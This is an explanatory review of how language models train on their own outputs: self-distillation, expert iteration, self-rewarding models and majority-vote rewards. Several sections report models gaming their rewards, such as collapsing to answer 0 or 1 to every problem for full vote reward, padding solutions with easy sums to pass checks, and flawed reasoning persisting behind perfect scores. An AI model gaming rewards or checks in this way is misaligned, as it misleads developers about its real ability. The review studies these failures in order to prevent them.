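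The same method can also collapse. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, 99.4 per cent of the trained student's answers hit the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote like this itself, but Cui and colleagues found that even before training began, it gave its highest scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict.

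Average accuracy on four tests rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent when answers that hit the length limit were excluded from training. Starting with a student that had first been trained on worked examples raised it to 16.4 per cent, partly because that student was better to begin with. In both cases the teacher stayed the same, but the student produced fewer bad answers for it to reinforce.

A good teacher may also fail to correct a student that is confidently wrong. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyse a common version of the method that uses only the tokens the student happens to write. In a choice between two tokens, the change in the written token's probability *p* is proportional to

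p × (1 − p)² × [log π_T(a) − log π(a)]

For the same gap between teacher and student, the change is more than a thousand times smaller when the student gives a token 99 per cent probability than when the probability is 50 per cent. The teacher's preferred token also rarely appears in the student's attempts, so the student seldom gets direct feedback on it.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose switching to the forward KL divergence wherever the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. This raises the probability of those tokens directly, whether or not the student wrote them. Compared with the common version, it improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in maths and 2.9 to 3.4 in code.

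## Expert iteration and the errors that pass its filter

Expert iteration trains a learner to imitate the best of its own attempts. It scores whole attempts instead of single tokens, and any error that its filter cannot detect can persist from round to round.

### From board games to language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with stones. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. A tree search, the expert, examines moves slowly by simulating thousands of continuations. Each round has four steps:

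1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move. It spends most of its effort on moves that tend to lead to wins.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those proportions.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

The expert can look ahead, so it usually plays better than the apprentice, and the apprentice can learn from it. A better apprentice makes the expert's search more efficient. A search guided by a trained network won 97 per cent of its games against the same search without guidance, whereas doubling the length of the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. Later apprentices beat experts from earlier in training.

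Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used a similar loop for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero began with random play and was given only the rules of each game. Its network learned to predict both the search's move choices and the final result. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

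Both systems guard against giving up on a good move too early. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's suggestions, and the Hex search tries every available move at least once. The greedy assistant that abandoned the better search tool after one failure had no such protection.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to language models in *STaR*. They gave a model with 6 billion parameters a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the attempts with the right final answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on this reasoning with the hint removed, much as self-distillation uses a teacher that has seen the solution.

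On a test of common sense with five options per question, accuracy rose from 36.6 per cent with worked examples alone to 72.5 per cent. The same model reached 60.0 per cent when trained to give answers without reasoning. The gain on school maths problems was smaller, from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent.

### What the rules of a game can check

In chess the intended objective is to win, and the rules determine exactly who has won. For a language model, the intended objective is usually reasoning that also works on new questions, and a right answer is only partial evidence of such reasoning.

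A single win is also weak evidence that any one move was good, since a player can blunder and still win. But the search tests each move against many replies, and the opponent improves along with the learner, so a blunder that once went unpunished will start to lose games. A flawed argument that reaches the right answer to a fixed question, however, passes in every round because the check stays the same.

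Guessing is right 20 per cent of the time on the common-sense test, and simple cues such as similarity of meaning raise this to about 30 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues found several kinds of bad reasoning behind right answers. One question asked where a small dog was likely to be barking after a squirrel ran home. The model reached the right answer, a tree, by arguing that squirrels are not small dogs. In another case, a model that had seen hints during training argued for an airport and then gave the correct answer, a train station.

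Sampling more varied attempts made this worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In the addition task, the model stopped improving and its written working became meaningless. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the method will amplify any bias that helps a model answer the questions in a dataset.

### Lock-in behind a perfect score

Suppose that 40 per cent of a learner's attempts at a question reach the right answer by sound reasoning, 10 per cent reach it by flawed reasoning, and the other 50 per cent are wrong. A filter that checks only the answer keeps the first two kinds, so one in five accepted attempts is flawed. An ideal imitator reproduces the accepted attempts in the same proportions:

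new probability of an attempt = old probability / total probability of all accepted attempts

Rejected attempts get a probability of zero. After one round, every answer is right, but the learner still reasons badly in 20 per cent of its attempts. That share has doubled from 10 per cent because the wrong answers have disappeared, while the ratio of flawed to sound reasoning among right answers remains one to four. The filter now accepts every attempt, so the next round changes nothing. The developer sees a perfect score and has no evidence that anything is wrong.

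A reward inferred from how training changed this learner would have the same blind spot. The probabilities of sound and flawed reasoning have both doubled, so both have an implicit reward of ln 2, or 0.69, when the penalty weight is 1. These equal rewards correctly describe the filter, which does not distinguish sound from flawed reasoning. An engineer who looked only at the final policy and assumed noisy optimality would instead infer a preference for sound reasoning of ln 4, or 1.39, which would come entirely from the learner's original habits.

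### Why real learners drift from the ideal

In practice the trainer keeps only a few attempts at each question. Suppose it keeps four, and the learner copies their proportions exactly. If one in five attempts is flawed, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four are sound, in which case the flaw permanently disappears from that question. Sound reasoning can disappear in the same way. After enough rounds, each question is left with only one kind of reasoning, and on about a fifth of the questions it is the flawed kind. The average share of flawed attempts across all questions is still one in five, but more rounds of the same training cannot restore sound reasoning to the questions that lost it. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so it may relearn sound reasoning from the others.

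A shortcut can also spread because it is easier than the proper method. When a learner applies the same two methods across many questions, each round changes the odds that it will use the shortcut:

new odds = old odds × (success rate of the shortcut / success rate of the sound method)

Suppose the learner uses the shortcut 20 per cent of the time. The sound method takes many steps, and slips spoil 40 per cent of the attempts that use it. The shortcut gives the right answer to 90 per cent of the training questions. If the learner gets no better at either method, its use of the shortcut rises from 20 to 27, 36, 46 and 56 per cent over four rounds. Accuracy on the training questions rises from 66 to 77 per cent. On new questions where the shortcut works only 10 per cent of the time, accuracy falls from 50 to 32 per cent.

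The same formula shows how an error can fade. If the training questions are varied enough that the shortcut succeeds only half as often as the sound method, its share falls from 20 per cent to 11, 6 and then 3. This works only if the learner cannot tell which questions suit the shortcut; otherwise, it may learn to keep using the shortcut on those.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter. To pass it, a solution needed the right answer, correct arithmetic, consistent intermediate values and plausible quantities, such as a whole number of people. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters generated eight solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems and was trained on the accepted solutions over five rounds.

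Zhang compared this filter with three others: one that kept a random solution to each problem, one that kept every solution with the right answer, and one that kept the answer most common among the eight attempts. In a fifth version, the model also learned to prefer solutions that passed every check over those with the right answer but flawed steps. The table gives accuracy on new problems from the same dataset and a measure of how similar the model's solutions to the same problem are.

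| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Similarity, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 0.32, 0.38, 0.47, 0.56, 0.64 |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.31, 0.34, 0.37, 0.39, 0.41 |
| Most common answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 |
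| Answer and steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 0.30, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35 |
| Answer and steps, with preferences | 80.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 |

The strict filter did better than the filter that checked only answers, even though it rejected about 34 per cent of the solutions with right answers in the first round and so left a third less training data.

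Flawed arithmetic also persisted, much as the one-in-five example predicts. With the answer filter, 15.9 per cent of solutions with the right answer failed the arithmetic check in the first round and 15.3 per cent in the fifth. With the strict filter the share fell to 9.1 per cent, and with no filter it rose to 21.2 per cent.

Zhang describes all the rejected solutions as lucky guesses, which is probably too strong, because the checks rely on simple text matching. The checks also let some errors through. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80 per cent of its readable sums are correct, or if it has no readable sums. A model could therefore pass more often by adding easy sums. The checks would also miss a solution that did the wrong calculation correctly and reached the right answer by luck.

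On harder maths problems that the model had not trained on, the strict filter raised accuracy from 45.5 to 51.2 per cent. Accuracy ended at 46.2 per cent with the right-answer filter and 48.0 per cent with the most-common-answer filter, although the latter never used the correct answers. Lucky guesses alone do not explain why the most-common-answer filter transferred better than the right-answer filter.

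### Gains that do not carry over

In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on the models' own correct solutions to maths problems. They found that accuracy fell on other tests even when it improved on the training task. After one round, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 24.9 per cent on MathQA, a separate set of multiple-choice maths questions, and from 53.6 to 40.1 per cent on science and maths questions from a general knowledge test.

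To fix this, they merged the trained model with the original after each round. They randomly discarded some of the changes to the weights, scaled up the rest to compensate, and averaged the result equally with the original weights. The next round started from the merged model. Merging brought the MathQA score back to 57.3 per cent after the first round. After the third round, the score was 12.8 per cent before merging and 53.4 per cent after it. On the general knowledge test, the model scored 54.5 per cent after the third merge, slightly better than the original.

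Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation. They estimated how much each layer contributes to maths by calculating how much removing that layer's weights would increase the model's error. The early and late layers mattered most, but self-training changed the middle layers most. In a model trained much more extensively on real maths data, the early and late layers changed most.

This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it. Training the model on a small set of real solutions also changed the middle layers most, so the cause may be too little data rather than the learner's own errors. The MathQA result may partly reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. Each question has five options, so 12.8 per cent is worse than guessing, and a model that had only forgotten some maths should not score that low.

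Merging can also remove useful changes. A smaller Qwen model's score on one set of word problems rose from 7.3 to 35.8 per cent after its first round, then fell to 5.9 per cent after merging. Merging, like a penalty for departing from a reference policy, keeps the learner close to its starting point whether the changes are good or bad.

### Does less variety mean less ability?

The loop can also narrow the range of solutions a learner produces. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for six rounds on pairs of its own right and wrong solutions. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on school maths, but the solutions became less varied. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 50 attempts stayed about the same. They conclude that training mainly moved good solutions the model could already produce to the top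 of its ranking.

Keeping solutions from all earlier rounds and choosing varied ones restored much of the variety. With 50 samples per question, a measure of distinct wording in the correct answers rose from 0.309 to 0.448. But the model solved 97.2 per cent of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 97.5 per cent with ordinary training. More varied wording therefore does not necessarily mean that a model can solve more problems, although a score so close to 100 per cent leaves little room for improvement.

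Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the narrowing in a close relative of expert iteration. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, makes attempts that pass a check more likely and attempts that fail it less likely. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

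1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a learner solves a problem once in eight attempts, so that *p* is about 1/8. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already so close to 1 that further training on the problem cannot noticeably raise that chance. But further training can still concentrate probability on the solutions the learner already favours, and the learner may lose the ability to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

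In one study, researchers trained a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent, so most of the training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and the last pass, its average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

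Earlier work had taken such falls as evidence that this kind of training adds no new ability. Chen and colleagues reply that the total combines gains and losses. On three held-out tests, the original model failed to solve 265 of 976 problems in 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve 38 of these but could no longer solve 152 that the original had solved, so the total fell by 114 despite some real gains.

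Luck could explain many of the apparent gains. If training had not changed the chance of success on a problem, a single success would be equally likely to come before or after training. With five successes, the chance that all five would come after training is 3 per cent. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more successes, and a few such cases could arise by chance among the hundreds of problems tested. The losses are better supported, because the original model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

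Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence of new ability in a separate experiment, where they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its success rate within 256 attempts then rose above the original model's on the two harder tests, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower that rate. On problems with no successes, training can only make the wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for solutions the model has not tried. Basic expert iteration cannot learn from these problems because it has no correct attempt to imitate.

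They then built a method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those with four or more in eight attempts. The table compares it with the original model and with GRPO on two tests:

| Test and model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, original | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, weighted method | 75.6% | 96.6% |
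| AIME 2025, original | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, weighted method | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted method is slightly less accurate on single attempts but avoids the losses over many attempts. Its largest gain is only three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and each result comes from a single training run. On the two harder tests, the model trained with it solved almost the same share of problems within 256 attempts as the original model. These results are good evidence that developers can prevent much of the narrowing, but weaker evidence that the method greatly expands what a model can solve.

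Scoring by the final answer also makes success over many attempts hard to interpret. A method that guesses the right answer 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Some problems that trained models appear no longer able to solve may therefore be ones the original model solved only by luck.

### How a sound check can add ability

AlphaZero shows most clearly that the loop can create ability, since it started with random play and came to beat a champion program. Its search calculated the consequences of moves using only the rules of the game, with no advice about strategy, and the network learned from the results.

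Language models can also build on what they learn in earlier rounds. Suppose a task needs two skills, and the learner succeeds at each 1 per cent of the time. It will complete the task on average once in 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts have a 2.5 per cent chance of including a success. If easier tasks first raise one skill to 90 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The learner can then imitate a solution it probably would not have found before.

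Zelikman and colleagues saw this pattern when they taught a model to add numbers of up to five digits without hints. It usually became good at one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy, which began near zero on sums of two or more digits, reached 89.5 per cent overall after 16 rounds. When they added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which it had not been trained on. When a model adds numbers, unlike in the common-sense test, a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong answer, so checking the answer also checks most of the reasoning.

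Expert iteration with a sound check still needs some successful attempts to select from. Zelikman and colleagues could not get it started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

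## Models that reward their own agreement or confidence

Expert iteration requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. When no answer key or checking program exists, developers can derive the reward from the learner itself. They can have it grade its own answers in writing, measure its confidence in them, or sample many answers and reward those that agree with the majority.

### Written judgements

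Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write answers and grade them out of five. They started with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples checked against human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded them, and the researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

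Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7 per cent of the time instead of 78.7. Most of its improvement as a judge came from people, through the grading examples that had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. Its answers more than doubled in average length, which may have led GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, to favour them. Yuan and colleagues left open whether more rounds would lead to reward hacking.

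Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared its written judgements with its implicit reward. In each of three rounds, the two disagreed on about half of the new pairs of answers, as often as random guesses would. One of them was wrong in each disagreement, so their average accuracy could not have been above 75 per cent.

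Zhou and colleagues then trained the two to agree and used only the pairs they agreed on. This improved the model's answers. But the two can share a bias. Both tended to favour long answers, so Zhou and colleagues had to add a separate correction for length.

### Votes and confidence scores

Majority voting suits questions with a short final answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 attempts at each maths problem. Every attempt that gave the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The updated model's answers then determined the majority for the next batch.

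A vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten other answers. Out of 32 attempts, the right answer gets about 13 votes and each wrong one about two, so training rewards the right answer. But if one particular mistake is more common than the right answer, training will usually reward the mistake, and further rounds will make it more common still, as in the earlier calculation with three responses.

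Confidence rewards do not need a final answer that can be compared across attempts. Log-probability is one such reward. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model is from treating every possible next token as equally likely:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

Here U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and π is the model's prediction. The score is zero when π is also uniform, and it rises as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens. A confident wrong answer can therefore score as high as a confident right one.

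He et al. compared several voting and confidence rewards, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the fall depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy than on the details of the training method.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure three properties of a self-assigned reward. Suppose the model makes *G* attempts at a question. Let rᵢ be the reward for attempt *i*, and let rᵢ* be the reward an answer key would give, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The noise is the average difference between them:

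noise = (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|

The coupling between policy and reward depends on r̃ᵢ, the reward that the attempt would get if only the model's own attempts counted:

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|

In ordinary majority voting, only the model's own attempts count, so the coupling is 1. It can be lower if other models also vote.

The skew compares under-rewarding, where right attempts get too little, with over-rewarding, where wrong attempts get too much:

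skew = (under-rewarding / over-rewarding) − p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here p_t is the share of attempts that are right. If errors affected right and wrong attempts at the same rate, the skew would be zero. A negative skew means over-rewarding is more common than it would be with equal error rates.

The noise under majority voting is easy to derive. Let p_m be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If that answer is right, every reward is correct and the noise is zero. If it is wrong, the attempts that gave it receive 1 instead of 0, which adds p_m to the noise. The right attempts receive 0 instead of 1, which adds p_t. All other attempts are wrong and correctly receive 0. The total is:

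noise = p_m + p_t

Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right answer and 4 give various other wrong answers. The noise, or share of rewards that are incorrect, is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If training shifts the split to 14, 1 and 1, the noise rises to 0.94. Once all 16 attempts agree on the mistake, the noise reaches 1 and the model appears perfectly consistent. The question then stops contributing to training (lock-in), because algorithms such as GRPO compare each attempt's reward with the group average, and all the rewards are now equal.

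The skew is harder to interpret. In the example with 8, 4 and 4, over-rewarding is twice as common as under-rewarding, yet the skew is 0.5 − 0.33, or +0.17. Majority voting cannot produce a negative skew on a single question, because p_m cannot be larger than 1 − p_t. The skew can be negative only when several questions are pooled. If the model also gets all 16 attempts right on a second question, 20 of the 32 attempts are right, and the skew becomes 0.5 − 1.67 = −1.17.

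A softer version of voting sets each attempt's reward to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. In the example, the common mistake would earn 0.5 instead of 1, and the right answer would earn 0.25 instead of 0. If the other four wrong answers were all different, the noise would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. But the mistake would still earn twice as much as the right answer, and the softer reward would add noise to questions where the majority was right.

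### Why over-rewarding does more harm

To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems, starting with perfect rewards and adding errors of a chosen kind. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. Tighter coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding at the same level of noise, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model towards a mistake, while failing to reward a right answer only weakens the training towards it.

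In a second test, they used ordinary majority voting and corrected some of its errors with the answer key:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

This comparison partly reflects how many errors there are of each kind, because a wrong majority always produces more over-rewards than under-rewards. Correcting all the over-rewards gives every attempt at a question with a wrong majority a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. Learning only from questions where its majority was right, the model did about as well as one trained with the full answer key, which reached 93.2 per cent. On these problems, a wrong label was much worse than no label, but without an answer key the developer would not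 know which questions to skip.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority voting often works better than its error rate would suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each update combines a whole batch of questions and changes weights they all share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if other wrong labels push in the same direction. If a batch becomes four times as large, a signal common to all its questions grows fourfold, while unrelated errors grow only twofold.

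Wilson and colleagues compared the update that majority voting would produce with the update from an answer key, using five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the voting update would still make right answers more likely on 82 per cent of these, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

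Randomly reversing 30 per cent of the rewards from the answer key also left the direction intact. On average, random reversals only shrink the update, to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its size. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed the direction.

These results concern single updates, however. Over a whole run, training with the answer key still led to better performance on new problems than training with voting. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, as with a widespread misconception.

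### Collapse onto a single answer

The most extreme shared mistake is to give every question the same answer. All attempts then agree, so they all earn the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem.

Shafayat and colleagues saw this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At its best, training with majority voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it matched training with verified answers. On a harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1.

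*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measures a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. The model had settled on 1 as its answer, so it was right only on the roughly 2.4 per cent of questions where 1 was correct.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority voting as the reward. By step 846, the model answered 0 to questions about a sugar solution and a moment of inertia, and earned full reward for both. The correct answers, 68.4 grams and a short formula, still appeared in its reasoning. An engineer who inferred the reward from the final answers alone would conclude that the model had been trained to say 0.

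The three-response calculation leaves out the shared weights that make this collapse possible. An answer such as 0 or 1 might win the vote on a few hard questions where the other answers are scattered, and each win could make the model more likely to give that answer to every other question.

### Which models can learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with very few examples, with wrong labels and with self-assigned rewards. Rewarding self-certainty made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote brought lasting gains only for a Qwen model that had already received extra training on maths.

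The models that learned well took longer to reach their maximum training reward. With only eight maths problems to train on, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard maths test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8. Llama's answers were more varied, but a language model used to judge the reasoning found that Llama's supported its correct answers less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was largely memorising answers.

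They then tested whether better preparation would help. They trained a base Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on 43,500 solutions with the reasoning written out, after which it could improve through majority voting. Preparing it with the same text and problems but no written reasoning did not work. The reasoning came from another dataset, and Rahman and colleagues had kept only examples with correct final answers, so much of the outside information entered before the model began to reward itself.

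### Remedies that slow the drift

Tan and colleagues propose letting several copies of a model vote together. The copies train on different questions, so they make somewhat different mistakes. The reward gives the majority answer more weight when the copies are more confident in it. When confidence is low, training uses fewer of the attempts that agree with the majority. At the end, the copies merge into one model.

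The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition maths problems and for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic. The rephrasing method also takes votes on a reworded version of each question.

| Source of the reward | Competition maths | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| Own written judgement | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Share of attempts that agree | 27.1% | 56.9% |
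| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 60.4% |
| Votes with rephrasing | 35.3% | not tested |
| Several copies | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

Tan and colleagues report that their method is 6.2 per cent better than the best self-rewarding alternative and 3.6 per cent below training with verified answers. These are relative differences on the competition problems, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, the method is 11.1 points ahead of the best alternative but 21.7 points behind training with verified answers. It also narrowed what the arithmetic model could solve, since the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 89.2 to 75.8 per cent.

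Copies can correct one another only where their mistakes differ. On the competition data, the joint vote was 4.9 points more accurate than the average copy after 40 per cent of training, but only 2.1 points more accurate by the end.

Taking votes from a frozen model prevents the voters from drifting. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the model before training and used those labels throughout. Training remained stable, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary voting. Switching to a constant answer no longer increased the reward, because the labels did not change with the model. But the original model's wrong votes stayed in the labels, so this method keeps the error from growing without removing it.

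Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, identified without an answer key by how often the attempts agreed. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data and did about as well as training on the whole set with verified answers. The self-assigned reward soon came close to its maximum, which left little pressure for further change. They note that the model could still collapse with longer training.

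*Don't Peek at the Answer* leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that training cannot directly make a popular answer more likely. Accuracy stayed close to that of training with true answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other methods that filter out uncertain votes or take the reasoning steps into account. It concludes that these methods reduce confirmation bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. None of the methods could detect a confident, unanimous answer that was wrong.

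### Remedies that add information

Early stopping needs a small number of verified answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the model's accuracy on them to decide when to stop. This kept most of the gains from voting. Accuracy measured on a sample that size is typically off by about 4 percentage points, so the check would easily detect a fall from 44 to 2 per cent but could miss mistakes becoming entrenched on a small share of questions. It also does not correct any of the votes.

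Verified answers help more when they are used in the training itself. *TraPO* (2025) combines them with self-assigned rewards on unlabelled questions and comes close to fully supervised training with 10 per cent of the labels. *GeoMin* (2026) uses its labelled questions to learn how right and wrong attempts differ, then uses that difference to identify which self-assigned rewards are reliable. With 10 per cent of the labels, it did better than models trained with all of them. These results suggest that a small number of verified answers can make many of a model's self-assigned rewards usable.

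The evidence can come from tools instead of people. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that pass a check by an outside tool. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so checking is most valuable on hard questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions to verify when labels are limited. Picking only questions where the model's attempts disagree would be risky, because it would leave out questions where they all agree on a wrong answer.

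## Whether biases grow over repeated rounds of self-training

A model rewarded for giving its own majority answer is, in effect, learning from its previous version. Cognitive scientists call it iterated learning when each learner in a chain learns from the one before, and they were studying it before modern language models existed. Their theory predicts which biases should survive many rounds.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

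*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses how a language changes when each generation learns it from the last. Each learner hears some sentences from its predecessor, works out how probable each possible language is, adopts one, and produces sentences for the next learner. All the learners share a prior, which is the probability they give each language before they hear anything. The prior stands for everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, whether innate or not.

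Whether biases grow depends on how each learner chooses a language. Some learners sample, adopting each language with the probability they assign to it. A chain of these learners converges on the prior, whatever language the first teacher spoke, because the prior influences every generation and the first teacher influences the chain only once. If learners instead always adopt the most probable language, the chain can exaggerate the prior.

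The paper's two-language example works equally well for two styles of answer, A and B. Suppose every learner starts out 60 per cent confident in A and sees a single answer from its predecessor. Half of all answers look the same in both styles. The other half fit the predecessor's style 95 per cent of the time. If the first teacher uses B, the chance that a later learner adopts A is:

| Learner | Samples a style | Picks the most probable style |
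|---|---|---|
| First | 35.9% | 52.5% |
| Second | 50.3% | 76.1% |
| Third | 56.1% | 86.8% |
| Fifth | 59.4% | 93.7% |
| In the long run | 60.0% | 95.5% |

The main difference between the two chains is that, after an uninformative answer, a sampler adopts A 60 per cent of the time and the other kind of learner always adopts it. In the second chain, any prior for A between 50 and 95 per cent leads to the same 95.5 per cent.

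Kalish and colleagues (2007) confirmed with human participants that such chains converge on the learners' biases. In one experiment of this type, the first person saw 20 points scattered around a descending line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine people, the points followed an ascending line.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran similar chains with GPT-4 without retraining it. They showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked it to estimate the chance of heads, and used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The chains started at 30, 50 or 70 per cent, but after 12 rounds most estimates were close to 0 or 100. They interpret this as GPT-4's prior. However, a learner that repeated the share of heads it had just seen would also drift to the extremes, because ten heads in a row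 would leave it no tails to copy.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that samplers can preserve the original language indefinitely if the number of examples each learner sees grows with the logarithm of the generation. For style B in the example above, the first learner would need about 38 examples, the tenth 57 and the hundredth 76. Every learner would then adopt B with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The extra examples all come from the previous learner, so they preserve mistakes as effectively as good habits.

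### From human chains to language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues apply this theory to language models that learn from their own outputs. They assume that each model picks the most probable hypothesis, and conclude that the chain of models settles on one that the prior favours. A filter between rounds can change the result by ruling out some hypotheses. For example, if a filter rejects an undesirable style A, the chain settles on style B.

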